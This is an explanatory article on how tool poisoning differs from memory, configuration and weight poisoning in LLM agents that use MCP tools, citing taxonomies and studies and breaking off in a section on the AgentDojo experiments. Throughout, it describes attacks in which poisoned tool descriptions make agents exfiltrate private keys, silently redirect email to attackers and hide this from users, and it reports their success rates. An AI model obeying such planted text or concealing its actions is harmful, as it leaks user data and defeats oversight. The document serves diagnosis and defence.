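# Telling tool poisoning from agent poisoning in AI agents that use many tools

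## How an agent uses tools and memory

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The agent acts through tools, which are programs that search the web, read a calendar, send mail or run code. Many agents also have a long-term memory, a store of notes kept between conversations. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries list the parts of such a system as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. They warn that each part gives an attacker another way in.

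Tool poisoning corrupts a tool, while agent poisoning corrupts something the agent carries from task to task, such as its memory. Both can cause the same visible harm, such as a private document being emailed to a stranger, but they need different repairs. Telling them apart requires knowing which text reaches the model, when it arrives and who wrote it.

### One round of work

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message. As Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model only emits a structured request. A separate program, which engineers often call the harness, runs the operation and passes back the result. One round goes like this:

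1. The harness assembles the planning context. This is all the text the model reads before choosing its next action, including instructions, the user's request, tool descriptions, retrieved memory and earlier results.
2. The model reads the planning context and emits a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and its arguments. For a mail tool the arguments might be the recipients, the subject and the body.
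3. The harness runs the tool with those arguments, or forwards the call to whoever operates the tool, and receives a result.
4. The harness adds both the call and the result to the planning context, and the next round begins.

The loop stops when the model writes a reply to the user and makes no further call.

The user's input is usually a small part of the planning context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, builds its first prompt. General instructions for the model and the definitions of all the tools come near the top, followed by a message about file permissions and network access, any instructions from a configuration file, further instructions gathered from several other places, and a note of the current folder. The user's request comes last. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest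 priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have.

After each tool call, Codex appends the call and its output and sends the whole text to the model again, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Text that enters the prompt therefore stays there until the conversation grows too long and Codex compacts it, replacing the list of items with a shorter one. Even then, some of the text's content may survive in the shorter version. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user, so a lot of outside text can accumulate.

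Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, put the same loop into symbols. Cₜ is the planning context at the start of round t, aₜ is the tool call the model makes in that round, and oₜ is the observation, meaning whatever the tool returns. Then

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {(aₜ, oₜ)}

In words, the next planning context is the old one plus the latest call and its result. The formula doesn't include the tool's code, which matters for diagnosis. According to Anthropic, Claude never receives a tool's implementation, only the schema that describes its inputs and the result that comes back. If a mail tool returns "sent", the model receives that word but no record of what the code did with the message.

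### Where tool descriptions come from

Many agents get their tools from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tool servers and giving them the servers' tool descriptions. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the "de facto standard" for communication among AI services, and in July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

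The application the user interacts with is the host. It contains one client for each server it connects to, and each server offers one or more tools. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) describes the order of events. Before any user request arrives, each client sends its server a tools/list message, and the server returns the name, description and input schema of every tool it has. When the user makes a request, the host passes it to the model along with this information for all the available tools. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The host then sends a tools/call message to the right server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

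The Model Context Protocol's specification *Tools* (2026) gives a weather tool as an example. The tool is named get_weather, its description is one sentence about getting the current weather for a location, and its input schema formally defines one required field, "location". That field also has a description, "City name or zip code". The server's author can therefore write free text in at least two places, and the model may read both.

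Developers want the model to take tool descriptions seriously. Anthropic's *Define tools* advises them to write very detailed descriptions, including when the model should and should not use the tool, and calls this by far the most important factor in tool performance. Anthropic's software then builds a system prompt from the tool definitions, some configuration and the developer's instructions. A sentence written by an outside server's author can therefore end up in the same block of text as the standing instructions of the company that runs the agent. One consequence, according to the six-agency Australian Signals Directorate guidance, is that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

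Some tool descriptions enter the context after the first prompt. Anthropic's tool search feature lets a developer hold back hundreds of tools, whose definitions are added only after the model searches for them. In such a system, the list of installed tools is a poor guide to which descriptions entered the model's context during a task, so an investigator needs the log of that task.

Users often see much less than the model does. Writing about early demonstrations of tool poisoning, the software developer Simon Willison observed that tool descriptions are visible to the model but that applications do not normally display them to users. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), some hosts do list every tool with its description and parameters, while others show a reduced list. Hosts also differ in whether they expand or collapse the details of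 each tool call on the screen.

Most hosts ask for approval before a call, but the dialog may not help much. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) examined two hosts, Claude Desktop and Cline, whose approval dialogs contain all the parameters of a call. Users have to scroll sideways to read long values, so an extra argument can be outside the visible area. People who approve dozens of calls a day also stop reading the dialogs. The protocol's specification recommends that applications show which tools the model has and ask users to confirm operations, but it leaves the interface design to each developer.

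A tool's description can change after the user connects the server. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server may change its list of tools over time and should notify client software that has subscribed to such changes. The NSA found that a server the user already trusts can often change its capabilities or its access to data without a new approval, and that end users are often unaware of this.

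MCP also lets a server attach short hints, called annotations, about a tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) warns that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Clients must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server.

### Reading and writing memory

An agent loses its planning context when a session ends. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every session begins with a fresh context. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists two things that carry knowledge between sessions: instruction files that people write, and notes that Claude writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds to any text, also persist. An agent's persistent state is everything about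 it that survives the end of a session.

An agent usually reads its memory before it starts a task. In an example from Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. Claude first lists its memory folder and finds two files, one with customer service guidelines and one with refund policies. It opens the guidelines, which include a rule to address customers by their first name, and then turns to the ticket. Claude views the folder first because Anthropic's software adds an instruction to do so to the system prompt when a developer switches on the memory tool.

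An agent can write to memory during a task or at the end of it. Under the same instruction, Claude records its progress as it works, because its context might be reset at any moment. For software projects that run over many sessions, Anthropic recommends ending each session by updating a progress log, which the next session starts from.

In this design, memory is itself a tool. A recalled note appears in the planning context as a tool result, in the same form as a web page or a calendar entry, so anyone reading the log later has to check which tool returned it. Other systems retrieve memories without waiting for the model to call a tool. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that retrieve relevant memories first and build the planning context around them.

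Xu and colleagues also supply a compact notation for an agent with memory:

A = (F, T, M, retrieve, update)

| Symbol | In words | In an office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A | The whole agent | The assistant |
| F | The function that turns a request and the recalled memories into actions | The language model with its weights and standing instructions |
| T | The set of available tools | Search, calendar and mail |
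| M | The contents of long-term memory | Saved notes about people, habits and past work |
| retrieve | The step that selects memories relevant to a task | Finding the note on how the user likes meeting summaries |
| update | The step that writes new information into memory | Saving the fact that a weekly meeting has moved |

For a task x, the agent first computes R = retrieve(M, x), the memories that seem relevant. F then takes x and R and produces a sequence of tool calls with their arguments. Afterwards, update(M, δ) produces the new memory, where δ is what the agent keeps from the task. For example, if a user once mentioned preferring vegetarian food, retrieve might return that preference months later when the user asks for a restaurant. Standing instructions and weights have no separate symbols and are part of F, because both shape what the model does with a given request and set of memories.

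Two steps, retrieve and update, connect the memory to the agent's behaviour, and Xu and colleagues insist on keeping them separate. A line stored in M that favours a particular tool has an effect only once retrieve selects it for a later task and the agent then chooses different tools or uses them in a different order. Many harmless tasks can come between storage and retrieval, and the conversation that produced the line may be long over by the time anyone notices a problem.

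### Indirect prompt injection

Web pages, messages, tool descriptions and recalled notes all reach the model as text, which can contain instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, rather than in the user's request. The attacker can therefore reach the model remotely, by planting instructions in data that an application is likely to retrieve. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) introduced the idea when most discussion assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model.

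*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) explains prompt injection with a job application. An employer's system gives the model a trusted prompt, which asks for a candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and untrusted data, the candidate's CV. The candidate has put a sentence in the CV that tells the model to recommend them above all other applicants. If the model obeys, the candidate has steered the employer's system without having access to it.

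The attack works because models "can't reliably tell a user's instructions apart" from ones in a web page, email or calendar event, as the Model Context Protocol project puts it. Roles such as those in Codex's prompt mark which text the model should prioritize, but the same model still processes all of it.

Zhou and colleagues count retrieved memories and tool descriptions, as well as web pages, files and emails, among the places where an attacker can put such instructions. The term therefore describes how an instruction reaches the model, not which component of the system, if any, remains corrupted afterwards. The text of a hostile web page may affect one task and be discarded when the session ends, or the agent may save part of it to memory.

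The damage an injected instruction can do depends on the tools the agent has at that moment. Willison named three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Researchers have shown the danger by combining a malicious description in a Google Calendar event with an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. Because people routinely combine tools from several servers, the Model Context Protocol project regards the risk as a property of the whole session.

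### An assistant whose mail goes astray

An office assistant might have a long-term memory and three tools (search, calendar and mail), each from a different MCP server. It would have all three of Willison's capabilities, as would almost any useful office assistant.

On an ordinary day, the user asks the assistant to send the notes of the morning's meeting to everyone who attended. The retrieve step finds a saved note that this user likes a short summary at the top. The model calls the calendar tool and gets the list of attendees, which goes into the planning context. In the next round, it calls the mail tool with those names, a subject line and the text. The tool returns a confirmation, and the assistant tells the user that the notes have gone out. The update step saves the group's new meeting day, Thursday.

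Some weeks later a colleague discovers that copies of the assistant's outgoing mail have been reaching an address that nobody in the office recognises. The user never asked for this, and the assistant's replies have looked normal throughout. The address could have come from any of four places:

- **The mail tool's code.** The model names the right recipients, and the program that sends the message adds one more.
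- **Another tool's description.** The search or calendar server supplies a description with an instruction about outgoing mail. The model reads it along with all the others and puts the extra address into the call itself.
- **A saved memory.** A note in M presents the address as one that should receive copies, and retrieve selects it when a task involves mail.
- **The agent's standing instructions or weights.** Someone has edited a configuration file, or altered the model, so that F adds the address even with clean tools and an empty memory.

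The first two cases would be tool poisoning and the last two agent poisoning. Replacing the mail tool would stop the copies in the first case, but in the other three the assistant would keep sending them through the new tool.

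## What makes a tool poisoned and what makes an agent poisoned

Two of the office assistant's four cases are tool poisoning, but only the first involves a corrupted mail tool. In the second, the corrupted part is the description of a search or calendar tool, which never sends anything. Diagnosing the poisoning means identifying the corrupted part, which may not be the part that does the visible damage.

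A tool is poisoned when its description, code or returned content has been corrupted so that connecting or using the tool causes harm. An agent is poisoned when the corruption is in something it keeps between tasks, which can be its memory, its standing instructions and configuration, or its model weights.

### Corruption in a tool

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Since July 2026, the catalogue's entry on tool poisoning has had three subdivisions, which match the three places where a tool can be poisoned.

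A tool can be poisoned through its definition, which is all the fixed text that explains the tool to the model: descriptions, parameter names, schemas, help text, annotations and examples. Because the model may read all the definitions together, a poisoned calendar tool can change how the agent uses the mail tool, even if the agent never calls the calendar tool. This is cross-tool influence, the effect of one tool's description or output on how the agent uses another.

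Poisoned code can work even if the model never reads or obeys a malicious instruction. MITRE's example, a mail tool that sends the requested message but silently adds a blind-copy recipient, is the first of the assistant's four cases. An attacker can put such code in the tool's first published version, insert it by breaking into the supplier's build process, or add it in a later update. Security researchers call it a rug pull when a change makes a tool harmful after someone has reviewed and approved it. Installed copies can keep running the malicious code after a registry has deleted the package.

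A tool can also return poisoned content, such as a false error message or an instruction mixed in with real results. The tool's operator can choose which calls to poison. A remote server could send poisoned results to one customer and clean ones to everyone else, so other customers who test the tool may find nothing wrong.

MITRE grades how well established each form is. Its highest grade, "realized", means that attackers have used the form in real incidents. Poisoned code, the one form that leaves no suspicious text in the planning context, has this grade. Poisoned definitions are "demonstrated" and poisoned responses only "feasible".

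In all three forms, a tool counts as poisoned only if it appears harmless and its effects differ materially from what it is supposed to do. A tool that openly deletes files is not poisoned, however badly an agent uses it. MITRE suggests the term "malicious package" for software that uses a tool only to carry ordinary malware and leaves the tool's advertised function unchanged.

### Corruption in an agent

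Memory is the easiest part of an agent for an outsider to reach, because ordinary conversation can change it. A user can say "remember that I prefer morning meetings", and an attacker can hide a similar request in an email. Memory poisoning is the form of agent poisoning in which the agent stores harmful content in long-term memory and retrieves it in later tasks.

An agent's standing instructions and configuration are usually stored in files. According to MITRE, an attacker who can modify these files may change the system prompt, alter the settings of connected tools, or switch off the rule that an agent must ask a human before acting. The change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the file.

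An attacker can poison model weights by publishing an altered model in a public registry for a victim to download. Nobody can find a harmful instruction by reading the weights, as they could by reading a memory file.

| Corrupted part | Who controls it | How long the corruption lasts | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description and schema | The tool's supplier | Until someone disconnects the tool or the supplier corrects the text | Other agents connected to the same tool |
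| Tool code | The supplier, or whoever hosts the program | Until someone replaces every running copy | Everyone who uses that version |
| Returned content | The tool's operator, at the moment of the call | One session, unless the tool repeats it or the agent saves it | Possibly nobody |
| Memory | The user and the agent's operator | Until someone deletes the entry | Usually nobody, unless several users or agents share the store |
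| Standing instructions and configuration | The agent's operator | Until someone corrects the file | Every agent that shares the configuration |
| Model weights | The model's developer, or whoever trained it further | Until the operator changes the model | Every agent that runs on the same copy |

### The replacement criterion

As a working criterion, a tool was poisoned if the harm ends when a clean tool replaces it. The agent was poisoned if the harm ends when the operator restores its persistent state from a clean snapshot, a copy saved before the suspected corruption. The operator has to make each change alone, leaving everything else as it was, and then run the same task again in a new session. The harm may end with only the first change, only the second, either one, or neither.

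| After replacing the tool | After restoring the persistent state | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm stops | Harm continues | Tool poisoning |
| Harm continues | Harm stops | Agent poisoning |
| Harm continues | Harm continues | Both are poisoned and either is enough to cause the harm, or the cause lies outside both |
| Harm stops | Harm stops | The harm depends on the tool and the persistent state together |

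Making both changes at once resolves the case in the third row. If the harm then stops, both the tool and the agent were poisoned. If it continues, and the replacement and the snapshot are clean, the source is elsewhere, such as a web page that the agent reads each time.

The criterion requires replacement because removal alone can mislead. If the office took the mail tool away, the stray copies would stop in all four cases, since the assistant could no longer send mail. The substitute therefore has to do the same job. The criterion also requires a new session, because the old planning context still contains whatever text the poisoned part supplied.

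Applied to the assistant, the criterion gives these answers:

1. **The mail tool's code adds the address.** A clean mail tool ends the copies and an older memory does not. This is tool poisoning.
2. **The search or calendar description asks for the address.** A new mail tool changes nothing, but a clean version of the search or calendar tool ends the copies. This is also tool poisoning, and the investigator finds it only by trying tools other than the one that sends the mail.
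3. **A saved note supplies the address.** The copies survive every change of tool and end when the operator restores the memory. This is agent poisoning.
4. **The standing instructions or weights supply the address.** This is agent poisoning too. A snapshot that contains only the memory would miss it, so the operator also needs the old configuration and a trusted copy of the model.

In practice the answer takes repeated runs, because a model can act differently on the same input.

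The criterion concerns where the corruption is now, which may not be the compromise entry point, the place where harmful content first entered the system. Researchers at Cisco found such a case in Claude Code and named it MemoryTrap. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance, describes how it worked. A developer copied a software project, let the agent help, and approved installing a package that the project needed. The malicious content then reached the agent's memory, the system prompt and the global configuration for hooks, which are scripts that run automatically. It kept influencing the agent across sessions, projects and reboots. Deleting the package would not have undone those changes, so this was agent poisoning, even though the harm came in through third-party software.

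### How the main taxonomies use the words

"Agent poisoning" has no settled meaning. Neither Microsoft nor OWASP has an entry with that name. The closest entry in MITRE's catalogue is "AI Agent Context Poisoning" (AML.T0080), which covers both long-term memory and single conversation threads. MITRE has separate entries for tool poisoning (AML.T0110), for changes to an agent's configuration, and for "AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning" (AML.T0099), in which an uncompromised tool retrieves data that an attacker has tampered with.

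The definition of tool poisoning widened in July 2026. An older wording, which still appears in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, limited the term to initially harmless tools that an attacker compromises after they have become part of the agent's environment. That wording excluded, for example, a mail tool that was malicious from its first release, but the current definition includes it.

Microsoft's first taxonomy, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025), lists "agent compromise" as a failure that only agents can have, and "memory poisoning and theft" as one already familiar from other AI systems. It puts corrupted tools under "function compromise and malicious functions". Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* presents the June 2026 revision, which adds seven categories. One, MCP and plugin abuse, includes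 poisoned tool descriptions and malicious servers that override the behaviour of trusted ones. Another, session context contamination, covers data that an attacker introduces early in a session to bias later steps.

A third addition, goal hijacking, differs from the first two because it describes what happened to the agent's behaviour without identifying which part needs repair. A poisoned tool description and a poisoned memory can both hijack a goal. Microsoft added the category because the first version did not separate how an attacker compromises an agent from the attacker's aim of redirecting its goal.

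*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives memory and context poisoning its own entry (ASI06) and puts poisoned components under supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04). The supply chain entry covers both tools and agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as compromised "tools, prompts, plugins, or agents". OWASP's separate list for MCP, released only in beta, defines tool poisoning (MCP03) as an attacker's compromise of tools, plugins "or their outputs". A reader could apply that definition to an uncompromised search tool that returns a hostile page, which MITRE expressly excludes.

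The nearest entries line up roughly as follows.

| What is corrupted | MITRE | Microsoft, 2025 and 2026 | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Tool poisoning: definition and instructions | MCP and plugin abuse | Tool poisoning (MCP03) |
| Tool code | Tool poisoning: implementation | Function compromise and malicious functions | Tool poisoning (MCP03), supply chain (ASI04) |
| A tool's own output | Tool poisoning: runtime response | MCP and plugin abuse | Tool poisoning (MCP03) |
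| Data that a sound tool fetches | Tool data poisoning, or drive-by compromise for a hostile website | Cross-domain prompt injection, knowledge base poisoning | Prompt injection via contextual payloads (MCP06) |
| Long-term memory | Context poisoning: memory | Memory poisoning and theft | Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) |
| Configuration | Modify AI agent configuration | Agent compromise | Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) |
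| One conversation | Context poisoning: thread | Session context contamination | Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) |

Two people can therefore describe one incident in different words and still agree on the facts. If a hostile email plants the stray address in the assistant's memory, "prompt injection" describes how the address got in, "memory poisoning" describes where it is stored, and "goal hijacking" perhaps describes its effect. Of these, only the location determines what the operator has to clean.

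### Hard cases

Suppose the search tool fetches a web page, the page contains an instruction to copy all mail to an unfamiliar address, and the assistant obeys. This is indirect prompt injection, and neither the tool nor the agent is poisoned. Replacing the search tool or restoring an older memory wouldn't help, because the model would still read the same page. It is tool poisoning only if the tool itself altered the result. The log may look the same in both cases, since the text arrives as a tool result. Fetching the page by another route can show whether the tool altered it, provided the page hasn't changed since. If the assistant saves the instruction to memory, the agent is poisoned from then on.

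*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) counts an instruction as indirect prompt injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. An oven temperature on a cooking website meets the first condition, but it is not an attack if the user asked the agent to follow the recipe.

A shared knowledge base is harder to classify. Many companies let agents search a common store of policies and manuals, and an attacker may slip a false document into it. MITRE mentions knowledge bases under tool data poisoning, but lists tampering with knowledge sources under changes to an agent's configuration. Bryan and colleagues list "targeted knowledge base poisoning" as a separate entry. The technology doesn't settle the classification, because the email assistant in their case study keeps its memory in a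 retrieval-augmented generation system, and many company knowledge bases work the same way. Such a system finds relevant passages in a store and adds them to the model's context.

Write access is a better guide to whether a store belongs to the agent. A store that the agent writes to and reads from in later tasks is part of its persistent state, even if other agents use it too. If other people maintain the store and the agent only reads it, the store is an outside source, and neither restoring the agent's snapshot nor replacing the search tool removes the false document. The store's maintainers have to remove it, and every agent that reads the store is exposed until they do. An operator should decide in advance which stores a snapshot includes, because the result of the criterion depends on that choice.

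A skill is a reusable package that adds an ability to an agent, usually with a text file of instructions and often with code, so it combines features of a tool and of standing instructions. MITRE counts skills as tools. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) treats them as a separate layer because they mix natural-language instructions with executable code and run with all the agent's permissions. It reports that the security company Snyk found attacks in both code and prose in every malicious skill it confirmed. Malicious skills seem to be a small share of the total, since a study of 98,380 skills in public marketplaces confirmed 157 as malicious.

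A skill from an outside supplier is best treated as a tool as long as replacing it ends the harm. Some malicious skills also write instructions into the agent's memory file or its identity file, a standing description of the agent's character. According to OWASP, instructions in the identity file remain after the user uninstalls the skill. The agent is then poisoned too, and the operator has to clean up both the skill and the agent. An instruction file that the agent's operator wrote has no outside supplier, so it belongs with the standing instructions, whatever the software calls it.

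In systems with several agents, one agent may call another as a tool. The office assistant might hand travel bookings to a booking agent and see only that agent's description and replies. If someone has corrupted the booking agent's memory, the classification depends on which agent the investigator is examining. For the office assistant, this is a poisoned tool, because replacing the booking agent with a clean one would end the harm. For the booking agent, it is agent poisoning, and its operator has to restore its memory. The investigator applies the criterion first to the assistant and then to the booking agent.

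This approach assumes that the reply came from the booking agent. Sotiropoulos and colleagues have a separate entry (ASI07) for forged messages between agents, where both agents may be sound and the fault lies in the channel. Microsoft's 2026 taxonomy also covers a compromised agent that claims a false identity or exaggerates its permissions to the coordinating agent.

Contamination that lasts only one session is not agent poisoning as defined here, because it never becomes part of the agent's persistent state. Starting a new session removes it, so no replacement or snapshot is needed. MITRE still groups poisoned threads with poisoned memory, because a thread can continue over several sessions. If the software saves a conversation and reloads it later, the saved conversation is persistent state, and harmful text in it poisons the agent. An agent in a shared chat channel may also reread one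 participant's malicious message whenever somebody else asks it for help. Clearing the agent's memory would not remove that message from the channel.

### Is the division artificial?

A sceptic could object that a tool description is itself part of the agent's context. The model reads it in the same stream as the standing instructions and the recalled notes, so a poisoned description would simply be one more way of poisoning the agent. The notation that Siu and colleagues use makes the point well:

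aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

In this formula, the model f picks its next action aₜ based on the user's prompt p, the record Tr of earlier actions and results, and the memory M, which includes the system prompt and saved preferences. The formula has no separate term for tool descriptions. In a system such as Anthropic's, where software writes the tool definitions into the system prompt, they would be part of M, along with the user's own notes.

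This is right for a single action. If the stray address appears in the arguments of a mail call, the call alone does not show whether the model took the address from a description or a note. But when the harness builds the planning context for the next session, it gets the description from the tool server and the note from the memory store. Removing both therefore takes two steps, disconnecting the server and deleting the note. Siu and colleagues themselves attach a source to every input, because their test of whether an action is authorised depends on where the instruction came from.

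The poisoned text also has a different owner in each case. The assistant's operator can delete a bad note from its memory within a minute, but can only refuse an outside supplier's tool description or ask the supplier to correct it. The supplier's other customers may also need a warning, whereas a bad note in one user's memory affects that user and the people whose mail went astray.

Microsoft recommends different defences for tools and memory. It advises operators to treat tool descriptions as code by verifying who signed them, pinning the version and watching for changes. For memory, it suggests requiring outside authentication or validation for every update and limiting which components have access. Checking memory updates does not stop a hostile tool description, because the server sends the description again at each connection.

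The objection also fails to account for tool code and model weights, neither of which enters the planning context as text. Siu and colleagues exclude both from their framework, which covers attacks through an agent's inputs but not tampering with training or code.

The division fails in some systems because harm may require both a tool and a memory. Suppose a saved note tells the assistant to copy all outgoing mail to the compliance office, and a poisoned address-book tool supplies the attacker's address for that office. Correcting either one ends the leak, so the criterion doesn't identify a single cause. The operator should still correct both, because the false address could mislead the assistant in another task, and the note would send copies to any new false address.

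Configuration causes a similar problem because the list of connected tools is part of the agent's persistent state. An attacker who edits that list can swap the real mail server for a hostile one. Either restoring the old configuration or putting a clean server at the hostile one's address ends the harm. But the attack involves both a poisoned tool (the hostile server) and a poisoned configuration (the edited list), so an operator who fixes only the server leaves the attacker's edit in place.

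Ownership is also a weaker guide when one company supplies the model, the memory and the tools. The customer may be unable to replace any of them separately, so only the supplier can apply the criterion. The parts can still fail separately. If memory is itself a tool, its code might return a false note even though the stored file is clean. The note would look like poisoned memory in the log, but restoring the file wouldn't fix the problem, and the supplier would have to replace the program that reads it.

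## How a poisoned tool affects an agent during a task

A poisoned description, poisoned code or a poisoned result could each put a stranger's address on the office assistant's outgoing mail, but they take effect at different points in a task and leave different traces in the log of tool calls.

### A description that changes the plan

The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, which Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer published on 1 April 2025. They used it only for malicious instructions in the descriptions of MCP tools, a narrower meaning than MITRE's current one. They demonstrated the attack on Cursor, a coding agent, with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's code was harmless, but its description contained instructions to read a configuration file and a private login key from the user's computer, pass their contents to the tool in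 an extra argument, and keep the user occupied with an explanation of arithmetic.

When the user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read the files and sent them to the malicious server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but even the expanded dialog did not show the part of the argument that contained the key.

The agent called the poisoned tool in that experiment, but another experiment showed that a poisoned tool can affect an agent without being called. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with a mail tool and a malicious server with a bogus addition tool. The addition tool's description contained a false technical rule that all email had to go to the attacker's address. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, the agent sent the message to the attacker. It didn't tell the user about the change, which was visible only in the arguments of the mail call.

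Invariant Labs called this "shadowing". It is a case of cross-tool influence. In a separate account, Beurer-Kellner attributed such influence to the way most clients join all tool descriptions into one prompt.

The office assistant's second case works the same way. The calendar server's false rule about outgoing mail arrives when the assistant connects, before the user has asked for anything. If the user has typed out the attendees' names, for example, the calendar tool may not appear in the log at all. An investigator who looked only at the tools in the log would examine the mail tool and find nothing wrong with it.

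Invariant Labs also warned of rug pulls. Beurer-Kellner gave the example of a developer who publishes a useful tool, waits some weeks for people to adopt it, and then adds hidden instructions to its description without the user seeing any difference. A rug pull is especially hard to notice when combined with cross-tool influence, because the user approved the malicious tool long ago and the visible log contains only calls to trusted tools. Invariant Labs therefore recommended that clients pin tool versions.

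### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

The Invariant Labs experiments showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of its success rate. They used 45 working MCP servers with 353 genuine tools to build 1,348 test cases, each with a harmless user request and a poisoned tool. They put the poisoned tool's description into the agent's system prompt, next to the server's genuine tools, then gave the agent the request and recorded which tools it tried to call and with what arguments.

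Some of the descriptions required the agent to read a private key before any file operation. Others required it to change the recipient of an email. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent used a genuine tool to carry out the harmful action.

The attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, averaged 36.5% across 20 model settings. It was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and reached 70.2% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 61.8% for GPT-4o-mini. The model that refused most often, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in less than 3% of its valid responses.

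The average attack success rate depends on two scoring choices. Wang and colleagues left out invalid responses, which raises the rate. They also counted an attack as failed if the agent tried to call the poisoned tool itself, although the description had clearly affected the agent in those cases. The descriptions therefore influenced more responses than were counted as successful attacks.

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. This can't be the whole explanation, since o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini were the small versions in their families. The figures are also a baseline for 2025, as newer models have replaced all of those tested, and no one seems to have published a rerun of MCPTox on current models.

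In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues took malicious instructions that other researchers had written for tool results and put them in tool descriptions, where almost none of them worked. Their explanation is that the model reads a description before it has any reason to act on it, and a bare command doesn't specify when to act. The descriptions that worked stated when to act, what to do and why it was supposedly necessary. A calendar tool's description therefore deserves a closer look if it specifies what must happen "before sending any email" and gives a security reason.

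A tool description that refers to another tool isn't proof of an attack, because legitimate tools refer to each other too. For example, a bank's transfer tool may well require the agent to call an identity check first.

### Why the effect can fade in a long task

MCPTox records how an agent responds to a single request, but an agent may need many rounds to finish a task. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a poisoned description still works late in a 20-round task. Their agent had a legitimate search tool and a malicious tool disguised as a translator. According to the translator's description, the agent should call it whenever retrieved text contained a certain corrupted string.

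Zhou and colleagues planted the string in one tool result per run so that the agent would encounter it at a chosen round from 2 to 20. They tested each of the 19 positions 20 times, for 380 runs per model, and counted how often the agent called the malicious tool in the round where the string appeared.

They call an attack ε-persistent if

P(aₜ = Tₘ | Cₜ) ≥ ε for every round t in which φ(Cₜ) = 1

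Cₜ is again the planning context at the start of round t, aₜ is the agent's tool call, and Tₘ is the malicious tool. φ(Cₜ) = 1 means that the trigger condition, here the corrupted string, is present. In words, the agent calls the malicious tool with a probability of at least ε in any round where the condition is present. Persistence is the lowest such probability across the rounds, so an attack that always works early but never works late has a persistence of zero.

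The simple attack's success rate came close to zero on most models. The attack failed from the start on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. On the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B, it had some success in early rounds, then almost none. Blunter instructions, such as a command to choose the malicious tool no matter what, lost their effect even faster. They often worked on Llama-3.1-8B in the first round but rarely afterwards, and they had little effect on Qwen-2.5 or OpenAI's o3-mini in any round.

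Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model was overlooking the condition as the context grew. If its reasoning did not mention the corrupted text, it would have no reason to call a tool to repair it. To test this, they started the model's reasoning with the words "Given the corrupted text" and changed nothing else. The persistence of the attack on Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 0 to about 0.9.

Any opening words might have had this effect, so the researchers also tried three neutral phrases in the same style, such as "We examined recent context". These did not consistently help. The experiment is good evidence that success depends on whether the model mentions the trigger condition in its reasoning, because the researchers changed the reasoning directly instead of only observing a correlation. In a few later trials, however, the model mentioned the condition and still did not call the tool.

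Stronger attacks can restore persistence: an optimised trigger succeeded in at least 65% of runs at every tested position in five different tasks.

The fading complicates diagnosis because a poisoned description may cause harm in one run but not in another where the trigger condition comes up later. The fading may not affect every attack equally. The corrupted string was a small detail in a tool result, surrounded by a growing record of other work. A false rule about outgoing mail applies to something the user has just asked for, so the model might be less likely to overlook it.

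### Poisoned descriptions of unrelated tools

In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cross-tool influence in multi-step tasks. They used AgentDojo, a standard test with 97 tasks and 76 tools for banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. In each area, they poisoned the descriptions of about 40% of the tools, choosing those that agents seldom use, and did not change the tools' code. The added text instructed the agent to do something else before using the tool, such as sending money to the attacker or forwarding emails.

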